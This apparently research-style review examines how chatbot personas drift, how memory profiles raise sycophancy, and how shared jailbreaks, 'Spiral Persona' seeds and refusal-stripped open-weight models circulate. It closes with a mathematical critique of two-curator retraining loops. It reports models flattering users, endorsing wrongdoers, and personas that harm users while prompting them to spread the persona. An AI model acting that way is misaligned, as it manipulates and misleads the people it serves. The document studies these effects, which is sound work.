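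The English threshold transferred to other languages less well than the English axis did. When Yoo and colleagues applied the threshold, the default assistant fell below it in all 30 other languages. Capping would therefore alter ordinary answers in those languages even without drift, usually most where training text is scarce. Steering along the English axis worked almost as well against a jailbreak in nine languages as steering along each language's own axis, with differences of about two percentage points. A developer could probably reuse the English axis but would have to recalibrate the threshold. The team translated its prompts by machine and had no human check them, which may account for some of the differences.

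A single direction may also miss part of what a persona is. Ding and colleagues found that steering along one axis did not restore the behaviour they had measured before the drift. Even a perfect cap would only keep a model near its trained default, so it could not remove flattery that came from training. The chatbots that endorsed wrongdoers from the Reddit forum did so in their first reply, before any drift could occur.

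### Memory and long histories

Memory features save notes about a user, or a summary of past chats, and add them to the context of later conversations. In the notation above, *c* is no longer empty when a new conversation starts, so the model can begin with a persona that differs from the default. The weights are unchanged, and the effect should end if the user deletes the notes.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested how real conversation histories affect sycophancy. For two weeks, 38 students in the United States used a chatbot for their everyday questions, sending 90 messages each on average. The researchers then gave five models either a student's conversation or a short memory profile drawn from it, and asked for personal advice. With the profile, overly agreeable answers rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet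 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 mini. Llama 4 Scout's answers changed with the full conversation but not with the profile, and GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either.

Some of this agreement may be appropriate, since a model that knows someone's circumstances has more reason to side with them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, counted only agreement with claims that needed correction or qualification. They gave 14 models 3,298 such claims, written to suit invented users, and varied the text that came before the claims.

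| Text before the user's claim | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of this user | +6.97 |
| Profile of a different user | Little change |
| Long technical conversation | −1.45 |
| Long conversation with personal content, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Profile of this user, then long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Profile of this user, then their long conversation | +3.53 |

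Personal content, rather than length alone, made the models more agreeable. The profile raised agreement in all 14 models, by 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. The effect was largest when the profile came right before the claim, which is a concern for memory features that insert such a profile close to each new question. Because the users were synthetic and their profiles unusually complete, the figures measure how sensitive the models are to such profiles, not how often real memories cause problems.

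Personalisation can change the user too. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people ask a model for advice every day for five days. Those with a personalised model came to differ from the rest in how they sought advice and shared information. If people share more with a model that remembers them, it would have more personal material to draw on and might agree with them even more. That loop is plausible, but a five-day study of users cannot establish that it occurs.

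### From a drifted conversation to the weights

Drift becomes part of the model only through training. For that to happen, users would have to rate drifted conversations highly, the developer would have to train on those ratings, and the trained model would have to behave differently in conversations that start normally.

Some evidence supports the first condition. Claude users gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or decisions, although nobody measured where those conversations fell on the Assistant Axis. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that approval depends on who is judging. When a user made an invalid moral claim, voters on Chatbot Arena (now LM Arena) preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries, annotators preferred the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. OpenAI met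 the second condition when it added thumbs ratings to GPT-4o's training in April 2025, but it has not said how many of the rated conversations had drifted.

The third condition is the least certain. Training on a drifted answer makes similar answers more likely after similar conversations, but it doesn't necessarily change how the model behaves in a fresh one. Williams and colleagues trained a model that misbehaved only with the vulnerable 2% of its simulated users. A model trained on drifted conversations might similarly learn to become a devoted companion sooner when a user is lonely, while remaining an ordinary assistant for someone who wants help with a spreadsheet.

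The effects of narrow training can also spread to unrelated conversations. Beckmann and Butlin discuss emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, pushes it into a broadly malicious persona. If training on highly rated conversations in which the persona drifted had a similar effect, the default persona itself would change. No published study appears to have tested this on a deployed model. A developer could test it by training one copy of a model with such conversations and another without them, then comparing their first answers in new chats.

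## Shared jailbreaks, personas and modified models

A drifted persona normally disappears when the conversation ends, but a user can save the text that produced it. Some users post this text for others to paste into their own accounts or into a rival company's model. Others alter a model's weights and publish the modified model. This selection happens outside the developer's product, where the developer has no ratings to discount or test results to overrule.

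### How jailbreaks circulate

People trade jailbreaks on forums and chat servers. Someone posts a prompt, others try it and report back, and readers copy the prompts that work. A prompt can spread widely only if strangers can use it without understanding why it works. Funny or shocking results probably help it spread, because people share them as entertainment.

Developers are also more likely to notice a popular jailbreak, because they can read public forums and the prompt appears in their logs each time someone uses it. If each use has a 1 in 1,000 chance of alerting the developer, the chance that the developer has noticed is about 5% after 50 uses and over 99% after 5,000.

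The developer can then make a quick patch by changing the filters or standing instructions around the model. It can also retrain the model on similar prompts paired with the responses the developer wants. A patch may block only the wording that people shared, while retraining can teach the model to handle variations. Sharing a jailbreak can therefore strengthen the rules it was meant to defeat, because the developer learns of a weakness it might otherwise have missed. If the developer overcorrects, however, the model starts refusing harmless requests.

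Websites that host jailbreaks can also intervene. PiunikaWeb (2025) reports that Reddit banned a forum for sharing ChatGPT jailbreaks in December 2025, without warning its members. Reddit cited a rule that usually covers interference with the normal use of the site. Such a ban makes jailbreaks harder for casual users to find, but closes a place where developers could learn about them.

### Personas that spread as text

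Other shared prompts recreate a whole character. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a wave of such characters that began around April 2025. ChatGPT users announced on Reddit that their AI had "awakened", and many then posted long texts by the AI about its own consciousness. The texts shared themes, especially spirals and recursion, so Lopez named the characters Spiral Personas.

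Users spread these personas with two kinds of text. A "seed" is a short prompt that brings out such a persona. A "spore" is a longer description of one persona, which lets a user recreate it in a new chat or on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half worked. One reader of Lopez's essay replied that the same text had recreated a persona on Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, but that reasoning models tended to return to their usual manner.

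Seeds keep spreading only if each one leads to at least one new seed on average. Suppose ten readers try each seed. If it works half the time, five get the persona, and at least one of those five must post a new seed to keep the numbers from falling. If the developer changes the model so that the seed works only one time in ten, only one reader per seed gets the persona, and every such reader would have to post a new one. A developer can therefore stop the spread without blocking every seed.

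Lopez collected the cases by hand from hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts. She had recorded 115 by the time she answered readers' questions, and guessed that the total was between 2,000 and tens of thousands. Her cases show that people posted this material and roughly when they began, but not how common the personas were among ChatGPT users, because she had no way to find people who kept theirs private.

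She also had few full transcripts, so in most cases an outsider cannot tell whether the user or the model introduced the mystical themes. She had no comparison group for her list of risk factors, which includes mental illness, heavy cannabis use and an interest in mysticism. Her judgement that most of the personas harmed their users is based on her own reading of the posts.

Lopez traced nearly all the cases to GPT-4o. Popularity could explain part of this, since an estimate she cites has GPT-4o answering 65% of ChatGPT queries. But it does not explain the sudden increase in early April, which Lopez attributes mainly to a March 27 update. If she is right, the trend began about a month before OpenAI withdrew its most flattering version, and probably with the late-March version that OpenAI restored after the withdrawal.

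In 2025 Lopez called it "a very consistent development" for users to start a project on the persona's behalf, such as a manifesto or a website, but her follow-up for the organisation CivAI, *Parasitic AI* (2026), puts the rate at about 30%. About half of the accounts she tracked had stopped posting such material since OpenAI first removed GPT-4o in August 2025. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026), citing The Verge, reports another sharp drop after OpenAI retired the model for good in February 2026. The personas could move to other models as text, but they seem to have spread much less without GPT-4o.

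### What spreads, and why

Lopez calls the pattern parasitic when it harms the user while using that person's time and effort to spread. One commenter objected that the users may have believed the AI was a sentient being in trouble. In that case they were acting out of misguided altruism, and any account of the spread would have to explain why the belief was convincing. Lopez answered that a user's good motives do not make the relationship less harmful. She also thought many users were motivated by self-importance, which the chatbot had encouraged.

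*Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, argues that a pattern of ideas is being copied and that the persona is only a symptom of it. A persona can therefore be gentle and seem sincere while the pattern behind it harms users as it spreads. The essay also expects the harm to depend on how the pattern spreads. A pattern that relies on a long relationship does better if the user stays well enough to continue it, whereas one that spreads through training data needs the user to upload a text only once, so it could survive even if it seriously harmed the user.

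The essay therefore predicts that distinct variants, each suited to a different route, should appear by late 2026. It treats continued uniformity as evidence against strong selection, but concedes that variants would take longer to appear if the trend stayed small. Posting fell sharply in 2026, so their absence would provide little evidence for or against strong selection.

This can happen without a model intending anything, because a model produces many texts, users post the most striking ones, and other people copy those. Lopez leaves open the possibility that some personas act deliberately, but she does not have the evidence to distinguish that from selection by users. TechRepublic reports that she also induced similar behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data ended in August 2024, so models could produce these themes without being trained on the 2025 posts.

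People also copy personas for more ordinary reasons, such as keeping a companion after an update changes how it talks. Interviewees in *Large Language Lovers* (2026) moved theirs from ChatGPT to Claude, Grok, Gemini and other models by copying memory logs and custom instructions. One said the companion on Grok said the same things but was "maybe a little less poetic". Users in *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) keep character descriptions and exported chats for the same purpose, and talk about the companion as something that "runs" on one service or another.

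Users can carry a companion's name, shared history and habits of speech to a new model by copying its description, but the new model has different weights. That was not enough for many supporters of GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the #keep4o campaign, found that participants saw their companion as inseparable from the model. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Users who think this way press the developer to keep the old model, while those who think a companion can move between models can leave for another developer.

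### Models altered to remove refusals

Users have the most control over open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Someone with the weights can alter the model until it stops refusing requests, then publish the new version. The original developer can patch its own service but cannot change copies that people already have.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted such versions on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, users published 3,471 altered originals and 8,164 repackaged copies, most of them compressed to run on ordinary computers. About 89 new originals appeared each month before November 2025. Then a free tool automated most of the work, and the monthly rate rose to about 338. These totals are approximate because a language model classified the entries and nobody checked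 its accuracy against human judgements.

Altered models are hard to remove because when Hugging Face deletes an original, its copies remain under other accounts and on other sites. At least 1,055 accounts produced altered models, but three accounts made 52% of the copies. Hugging Face has since removed one of those three accounts, which had published 936 copies, but 10a Labs found that versions of those copies still circulate.

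*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the best source for download figures. It identifies 11,598 altered models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, or about 1.7%. They averaged 15,461 downloads each, which implies roughly 179 million in total. The average is a poor guide to a typical altered model, because even the tenth most popular had about 2.6 million downloads, so the top ten account for at least 14% of the total. Downloads also overstate the number of users when one person or automated system fetches the same model many times.

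The two counts should not be added together or read as a trend. Lin and colleagues included models from 2023, used a different method to find them, and, unlike 10a Labs, did not separate originals from copies.

Ease of use seems to affect which altered models people choose. 10a Labs found 1,643 public software projects that used, recommended or defaulted to an altered model. One family of models powered 30% of them, mainly because a popular download service offered it by default. The number of new projects began to grow faster in mid-2025, as that service matured and months before a new tool increased the supply of altered models. A model can therefore become popular because it takes one command to install, even if users would prefer another model's character.

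The largest group of projects, 37%, were general chatbots. 10a Labs classified 25% of the projects as explicitly malicious, such as tools for fraud or malware, and the rest as ambiguous. An analysis that 10a Labs cites found that models altered to remove refusals complied with only 74.1% of unsafe requests.

A developer has the most influence over an open-weight model before release, because users can remove refusals more easily than they can restore knowledge that was filtered out of the training data. Altered copies do not change the developer's own model unless their outputs end up in its later training data.

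### How shared text returns to training

An early example of shared outputs becoming training data is Vicuna, an open model that researchers trained in 2023 on ChatGPT conversations people had posted to the website ShareGPT. OpenAI had shaped ChatGPT's answers through training, and users then chose which conversations to post, so both influenced Vicuna. Users had little reason to share routine answers, so Vicuna probably learned more from the conversations they found impressive or amusing.

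Shared text can also reach a model indirectly, through the web pages that developers collect for pre-training. Some Spiral Persona manifestos were openly written to be collected this way. Lopez recommends that developers remove this material from training data. One person who replied to her essay doubted that this would work for long, because the themes existed separately before 2025 and could recombine in another form. If they did, a filter for spirals would miss the new version.

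Three recent studies used Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers draw on, to estimate how much AI-written text is on the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for errors in the software that detects AI text. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, used one detector and did not correct for its errors. The marketing firm Graphite examined only articles, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

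| Study | Pages counted | Share written or edited by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | About 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages published since ChatGPT's release | Over a third |
| Graphite, reported by Axios | New English articles since early 2025 | About half, mainly written by AI |

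Much of the variation comes from what each study counted. Old pages lower the share for the web as a whole, and people often produce articles with AI. The gap between 24% and 10% is harder to explain, because both teams used the same detector. It probably reflects the correction for errors and different rules about which pages to include and how much AI editing to count.

The studies also report different trends. Graphite found that the AI share of new articles has been flat since early 2025, whereas Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share of all pages has been rising faster, by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025 compared with 4.6 in the two years before. Both can be true, because the overall share keeps rising as long as new pages contain more AI text than old ones.

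Readers did not choose most of this text. The least-linked websites, such as those of small businesses and local clubs, account for 79% of the increase since late 2021. In August 2026, AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the least-linked group and 11.6% in the most-linked one. A roofing firm owner who publishes a chatbot's first draft has selected it only by judging it good enough.

Even so, this text can pass a model's style on to later models. Bestvater and colleagues compared pages from 2026 with a snapshot from 2023 and found that em dashes were about twice as common. Sentences that deny one description before offering another, a pattern common in chatbot writing, had nearly tripled in frequency. These are habits of style, and the studies did not measure whether values such as honesty or deference spread the same way.

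The figures describe the archive, not any company's training data. If a developer's filter removed half of the AI-written pages and nothing else, the AI-written share would fall from 24% to about 14%. A developer that favoured well-linked websites would also start with less AI text. The share alone cannot predict the effect on a model's character, because a few documents about how AI systems behave can matter more than many roofing advertisements.

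## A mathematical model of two curators

Counts of AI text on the web measure how much model output is available to train later models, but not how many rounds of selection and retraining eventually change a model. Researchers have worked out this long-run effect for simplified cases, starting with a single curator whose preferences never change.

### One curator choosing from a pool

The image generator Midjourney answers a request with four pictures and lets the user enlarge one. The public dataset JourneyDB contains only enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns from images that someone preferred to the alternatives. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) study what happens when this process repeats. In this repeated retraining, also called a self-consuming loop, a model produces outputs,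 a curator selects some, and the next model trains on the selection.

The curator in their theory uses Bradley–Terry selection, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to larger groups. The curator gives each output *x* a reward *r*(*x*), draws a pool of *K* outputs from the model, and picks one of them with probability

P(pick *x*ₖ) = exp(*r*(*x*ₖ)) / [exp(*r*(*x*₁)) + … + exp(*r*(*x*_K))].

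If the four outputs in a pool have rewards of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the curator picks the best one 61% of the time, the second-best 22% of the time and each of the others 8% of the time.

To see how one round changes the model, let *p*(*x*) be the probability that it produces *x*. After selection, that probability becomes *p*(*x*) × *H*(*x*), where

*H*(*x*) = average of *K* × exp(*r*(*x*)) / [exp(*r*(*x*)) + *S*].

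Here *S* is the sum of exp(*r*) over the other *K* − 1 outputs in the pool, and the average is over all the pools the model might produce. The factor *K* appears because *x* could occupy any of the *K* places.

Now divide the top and bottom of the fraction by *K* and let the pool grow. The term exp(*r*(*x*))/*K* shrinks to zero. By the law of large numbers, *S*/*K* approaches the average of exp(*r*) over everything the model produces. This gives

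new *p*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*)) / (average of exp(*r*)).

With a large pool, one round therefore multiplies each output's probability by exp(*r*), then rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

Small pools have a weaker effect. Suppose half of a model's answers are candid and half are flattering, and the curator scores candid answers one point higher. One round raises the candid share to 62% with pools of two, 68% with pools of four, and 73% in the large-pool limit.

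Repeating the large-pool step *t* times gives

*p*ₜ(*x*) ∝ *p*₀(*x*) × exp(*t* × *r*(*x*)),

where *p*₀ is the original model and ∝ means "proportional to". This is the formula for preference training that Shapira and colleagues used, with the optimisation pressure β equal to the number of rounds. Ferbach and colleagues found the equivalence surprising, because nobody in the loop trains on a reward signal. People only choose what to keep, and the next model imitates it. Users who share their favourite outputs can thus train later models towards their own tastes without rating anything.

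Ferbach and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the model produces only the outputs with the highest reward, in the same relative proportions as the original model did. This holds for any pool size of at least two, if the original model produced such outputs with positive probability. The average of exp(*r*) rises every round by an amount that depends on how much exp(*r*) varies between outputs. Change is therefore fast while outputs differ widely in reward and slows as their rewards become similar.

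The team tested the theory on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, the generator produced 50,000 images and the selection rule kept 2,500. When the reward rose with a classifier's confidence that an image showed an aeroplane, the generator's output collapsed to aeroplanes.

In a second test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it thought most likely. The reward was not designed to favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the mix of classes became increasingly uneven unless the team added real images back in. A model's character could shift in a similar way, because users who reward confident answers would also spread any habits that tend to accompany confidence.

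### Adding a second curator

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, put two curators into the loop. The Owner is the developer and the Public is the community of users. They have separate reward functions, *r*O and *r*P, and each round has four steps:

1. The Owner draws pools from the current dataset and applies Bradley–Terry selection with *r*O.
2. The Owner trains the next model on the selected outputs.
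3. The Public draws pools from the new model's outputs and selects with *r*P, for example by upvoting or sharing.
4. The Public's picks join the dataset, from which the Owner draws in the next round.

Falahati and colleagues assume that training reproduces the selected data exactly, that neither curator's preferences change, and that the original data eventually make up a negligible share of the dataset. They ask which outputs survive if the loop runs forever. Their answer depends on each curator's favourites, the outputs that curator rewards most.

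| The curators' favourites | Theorem | Outputs that survive |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 1 | The shared favourites |
| Partly the same | 3 | Only the shared favourites |
| Entirely different | 4 | Those of the Owner's favourites that the Public likes best |

In all three cases, everything else dies out exponentially fast and the survivors keep their original relative proportions.

Under Theorem 1, complete agreement reduces variety. If both curators had the same single favourite reply to a cover letter, the model would eventually give that reply to every applicant. Falahati and colleagues call this a "consensus trap" and suggest that some disagreement may be necessary for a healthy system. Their other theorems do not support this. For a given set of Owner's favourites, a Public with different tastes leaves the same number of survivors or fewer. Disagreement may slow the loss of variety in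 this loop but does not prevent it. Variety lasts only if the curators are indifferent between many outputs.

Theorem 3 describes a compromise. Suppose the Owner likes blunt candour and warm candour equally, while the Public likes warm candour and flattery equally. Only warm candour survives, because neither curator selects against it. Falahati and colleagues compare this to a lowest common denominator, since the loop also removes specialised or original work that only one side values.

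Theorem 4 matters most for a conflict over values. If it is right, the Owner sets the range of possible outputs and the Public can only choose within it. Users could influence a model's manner where the developer had no preference, but they could never make it flattering if the developer preferred candour. Falahati and colleagues attribute this to the Owner's "first-mover advantage".

Theorem 5 states that when the curators' favourites differ, the loop cannot have all three of the following properties:

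- **Full coverage:** outputs that only the Owner ranks highest and outputs that only the Public ranks highest both keep a share.
- **Symmetric influence:** exchanging the two curators' rewards would not change the result.
- **Independence from the start:** any two original models that can produce every output lead to the same result.

Falahati and colleagues conclude that a designer must give up at least one of them. This conclusion applies to curators who select one after the other in every round. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, a later paper by the same team (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), shows that a loop can keep both sides' favourites if a randomly chosen curator makes each selection.

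### Whose selection the next model inherits

*The Alignment Game* describes the loop in two inconsistent ways. In the four steps, the Public's picks are added to the dataset, so the Owner's next selection is made partly from what the Public chose. In the idealised equations, the next model is exactly the Owner's selection from the previous one. The equations also define the Public's selection, but the formula for later models doesn't use it.

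The two versions lead to different outcomes. The calculations below are an independent check based on the paper's published definitions. The paper's proofs are in a separate extended version, so an additional assumption there could explain any disagreement between these calculations and the paper.

Take the idealised equations first. If only the Owner's selection counts, large pools give

*p*ₜ ∝ *p*₀ × exp(*t* × *r*O).

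All of the Owner's favourites survive, whatever the Public thinks of them. This agrees with Theorem 1 but not Theorem 3, because even the favourites that the Public dislikes survive. It agrees with only half of Theorem 4, since the Owner sets the range but the Public does not refine anything within it.

Now suppose that both selections reach the next model. The Owner's step multiplies each probability by exp(*r*O) and the Public's step multiplies it by exp(*r*P), so after *t* rounds

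*p*ₜ ∝ *p*₀ × exp(*t* × (*r*O + *r*P)).

The output with the highest total reward wins. With large pools and both selections passed on, the order of the two steps makes no difference in the long run, because multiplying by two numbers gives the same result in either order. *Pluralistic Alignment in Recursive Retraining of Generative Models* (Falahati, 2026), a master's thesis on the same kinds of loop, maintains instead that order plays a critical role. Step 4 also keeps the dataset's older contents, which slows the change but does not alter which output wins.

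The summed formula is consistent with Theorem 1, since outputs that both curators rank highest must have the highest total. It is also consistent with Theorem 3, because a shared favourite gets the maximum from each curator and no other output can match that total.

Theorem 5 also holds. An Owner-only favourite and a Public-only favourite can both survive only if their totals tie. Tied outputs keep their starting ratio, so the result depends on the original model. If the totals differ, at least one favourite disappears and coverage is incomplete.

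Theorem 4 does not hold under the summed formula. When the curators have different favourites, the highest total can belong to an output that is neither curator's favourite, or even to the Public's favourite.

### An example with three kinds of answer

Consider again an applicant who asks whether a cover letter is ready to send. The model can be candid, flattering, or warm but candid. These rewards and starting shares are invented:

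| Answer | *r*O | *r*P | Total | Starting share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 2 | 0 | 2 | 45% |
| Flattering | 0 | 2 | 2 | 45% |
| Warm but candid | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 10% |

A gap of 2 means that a curator picks the preferred of two answers 88% of the time. The Owner picks candour over flattery at that rate, and the Public does the reverse. Each curator picks the warm but candid answer over the other's favourite 82% of the time, and picks its own favourite over the warm answer only 62% of the time.

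The curators have no favourite in common, so Theorem 4 applies, and candid answers should take over. The large-pool formulas give the following shares after five rounds:

| What the next model inherits | Candid | Flattering | Warm but candid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both selections | 2.9% | 2.9% | 94.3% |
| The Owner's selection only | 98.2% | Under 0.01% | 1.8% |
| Both selections, with *r*P = 4 for flattery | Under 0.01% | 99.8% | 0.1% |

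When both selections count, the warm but candid answer rises from 10% to 23% in the first round and to 45% in the second, when it becomes the most common answer. Theorem 4 does not capture this outcome because it classifies the curators only by their favourite answers and does not account for a second choice that both like.

In the last row, the Public picks flattery over candour 98% of the time instead of 88%. Neither curator's favourite has changed, so the prediction of Theorem 4 stays the same, but flattery now has a total of 4 and takes over. In this example, flattery takes over whenever its public reward exceeds 3. When two curators conflict, which one prevails depends partly on how strong their preferences are.

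#### How the Owner can prevail

An Owner can win by selecting more sharply. If we multiply all the Owner's rewards by *w* and keep the Public's reward for flattery at 4, the totals become 2*w* for candour, 4 for flattery and 1.5*w* + 1.5 for the warm answer. Flattery wins while *w* is below about 1.67, the warm answer wins between 1.67 and 3, and candour wins above 3. Theorem 4 therefore holds here when the Owner selects more than three times as sharply as in the original example. Candour would also win if the Owner ran four rounds of selection for every round of the Public's.

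The Owner could remove flattering answers instead of giving them low scores. Removing a fraction *f* of them each round multiplies their probability by 1 − *f*, which equals adding ln(1 − *f*) to their reward. Removing half would lower flattery's total from 4 to 3.3, and flattery would still win. Removing more than 63% would lower the total below 3, and the warm answer would win. If the Owner removed all of them, the warm answer would have a 97% probability after five rounds, however much the Public liked flattery.

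#### Starting shares and the number of rounds

Selection can make existing kinds of answer more common, but it can't create new ones. If the original model never gave warm but candid answers, none would appear in this idealised loop, and candid and flattering answers would stay tied at 50% each. If warm but candid answers began at 0.1%, they would take seven rounds to become the majority. Earlier character training can therefore have a lasting effect by making a good compromise common enough for both curators to find.

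The change takes only five rounds because the invented preferences are strong. If every reward were one-fifth as large, each curator would prefer its own favourite to the other's by about 60 to 40, and the same change would take 25 rounds. A developer might complete 25 minor updates in a few years, but not 25 new generations of models.

#### A reason to exaggerate

The summed formula also gives each curator a reason to exaggerate, although Falahati and colleagues prove in Theorem 6 that neither can gain by selecting according to false preferences. Suppose the Public's true reward for flattery is 2. If it selects honestly, the loop settles on the warm answer, which is worth 1.5 to the Public. If it selects as though flattery were worth 4, the loop settles on flattery, which is worth 2. Users who upvoted every compliment without reading the rest of the answer would be exaggerating in this way,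 whether or not they meant to. The Owner has the same incentive, and if both exaggerate, the sharper selector wins.

### Small pools and opposite tastes

The summed formula assumes large pools, but a person choosing between two answers has a pool of two. Falahati and colleagues prove in their later paper that the difference between the formula and the actual effect of a pool of *K* answers shrinks at least as fast as √(log *K*/*K*), up to constants. This bound allows a sizeable error when *K* is 2.

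In the three-answer example, small pools delay the outcome but don't change it. When both curators use pools of two, the warm answer reaches about 62% after five rounds instead of 94%.

Pool size matters more when the totals tie. Suppose every answer is either candid or flattering, and the Owner prefers candid answers by 2 while the Public prefers flattering ones by 2. With very large pools, the Owner raises the candid share and the Public lowers it by the same factor, so the share is unchanged after each round. With smaller pools of equal size, the kind of answer that is already more common tends to take over.

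This happens because a curator has a choice only when the pool contains both kinds of answer. If 70% of answers are candid and each pool holds two, 42% of the pools are mixed, and the Owner's selection raises the candid share to 86%. Only 24% of the pools are then mixed, so the Public has fewer chances to pick flattery and lowers the share only to 77%. The candid share has grown by seven percentage points in a full round, although the curators are equally determined. The same two steps lower a starting share of 30% to 27%.

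The turning point depends on which curator selects first. Candour takes over from any starting share above about 41% if the Owner selects first, but it needs about 59% if the Public does. Selecting first is therefore an advantage, but it changes the outcome only when the starting share is between those two figures. Outside that range, the original model's share of candour determines the outcome.

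Larger pools weaken the advantage of being common. When nearly all answers are candid, a full round multiplies the odds of candour over flattery by about 2.4 with pools of two, but by only 1.05 with pools of 100. In pools that large, a slight difference in the totals would soon outweigh this advantage.

### What the experiments can distinguish

Falahati and colleagues ran two small experiments in which formulas replaced both curators. The first used points on a plane instead of text. Each curator had a circle of radius 1 and gave a reward of 1 to any point inside it. Outside the circle, the reward was −2 times the distance to the edge. The circles coincided in one version, overlapped in another and were separate in the third, where the Owner's circle was centred at (0, 0) and the Public's at (3, 0).

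The experiment started with 1,000 points scattered over a square and ran for 100 rounds. In each round, the Owner selected 100 points, a simple statistical model learned their distribution and generated 200 new ones, and the Public picked 50 of these to add to the training data. After 100 rounds, the original points would still have made up a sixth of the data if nothing had been removed.

The points gathered inside the circles when the circles coincided, and in the overlap when they only partly overlapped. These results fit Theorems 1 and 3 and the summed formula equally well. Falahati and colleagues report that, with separate circles, the points settled in the part of the Owner's circle that the Public liked best, and they take this as confirmation of Theorem 4.

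The result counts against the version of the loop in which only the Owner's selection matters, since nothing would then have pulled the points toward the Public's side of the circle. But it cannot distinguish Theorem 4 from the summed formula, because of where the circles are. The point on the Owner's circle nearest to the Public's circle is (1, 0), where the Owner's reward is 1 and the Public's is −2. At (2, 0), the nearest point on the Public's circle, the rewards are reversed. Both points have a total of −1, and no other point has a higher total.

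Theorem 4 predicts that the points will gather at (1, 0), while (1, 0) and (2, 0) are equally good under the summed formula. In a tie, small pools and chance can favour one side, and the Owner selects first, so a finite experiment could easily end at (1, 0) under either account. The rewards also drop abruptly from 1 to 0 at the edge of each circle, although the theorems assume continuous rewards.

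The second experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and the curators judged sentences only by their number of words. It started with 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia articles. In each round, the Owner selected 1,000 sentences, GPT-2 trained on them and wrote 2,000 new ones, and the Public selected 1,000 of those. When both curators preferred sentences of exactly four words, the average length reached four words within ten rounds.

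The other two cases are harder to interpret because the preferred lengths in the paper's description of the experiment differ from those in the caption of the results graph.

| Case | Preferred words in the description | Preferred words in the caption | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | Owner 2–4, Public 4–6 | Owner 1–3, Public 3–5 | About 3–4 |
| Separate | Owner 1–3, Public 5–6 | Owner 3–4, Public 5–6 | About 4 |

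The discrepancy matters most when the ranges are separate. If the Owner wanted three or four words, as in the caption, an average of four is at the end of the Owner's range closest to the Public's, which fits Theorem 4. If the Owner wanted one to three words, an average of four falls between the two ranges and looks like a compromise, which Theorem 4 rules out. The paper's discussion also gives the Owner's range as three to four, so the caption is probably right. An average of four could also come from a mixture of short and long sentences.

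Even with the caption's ranges, the result may not distinguish the two accounts. The paper does not give the reward formula for sentence length. If rewards fell with distance as they did for the circles, four and five words would have the same total reward, and the experiment would have the same tie.

Doubling the Public's rewards everywhere in the circle experiment would break the tie. Both curators would keep the same favourites, so Theorem 4 would still predict (1, 0), but the total there would fall to −3 while the total at (2, 0) would rise to 0. If the points then gathered at (2, 0), inside the Public's circle, the Public would have overruled the Owner because its preference was stronger.

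## What changes the long-run outcome of repeated retraining

*The Alignment Game* describes two curators who take turns selecting answers, never change or disguise their preferences, and shape a single model. Researchers have relaxed these assumptions one at a time, and each change can alter which answers survive.

### A random curator for each selection

In the basic loop, an answer has to get past both curators. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati and colleagues let chance decide which curator makes each selection, so one curator's approval is enough. They call this pluralistic curation. If the Public makes a share *s* of the selections and the Owner makes the rest, large pools give

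new *p*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) × [(1 − *s*) × exp(*r*O) / (average of exp(*r*O)) + *s* × exp(*r*P) / (average of exp(*r*P))].

The basic loop multiplies the two curators' effects, while this loop averages them. An answer the Owner dislikes can therefore survive on the Public's selections alone. Falahati and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the model settles on a mixture of both curators' favourites. The more the two tastes differ, the closer the Public's favourites come to a share *s* of the output. The weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing gains between two parties, gives the same split if each curator's bargaining weight equals its share of selections.

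Suppose the cover letter example has only candid and flattering answers, and each curator again prefers its own favourite by 2. If the Public makes 30% of the selections, the formula gives a long-run share of 24% flattering answers, whatever the starting shares. If the Public makes fewer than 12%, flattering answers die out. Order has no effect because neither curator goes first. The developer can suppress flattery without outside data, but it must limit the share of selections that users make.

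However, compromise becomes harder. In the earlier example, a warm but candid answer worth 1.5 to each curator grew from 10% of answers to a majority in three rounds. With random curators and equal shares, that takes 34 rounds. If the answer were worth only 1.2 to each curator, it would still win in the basic loop, but here it would die out, leaving candour and flattery at 50% each. Falahati therefore treats long-run alignment as a problem of mechanism design, the choice of rules for combining people's preferences.

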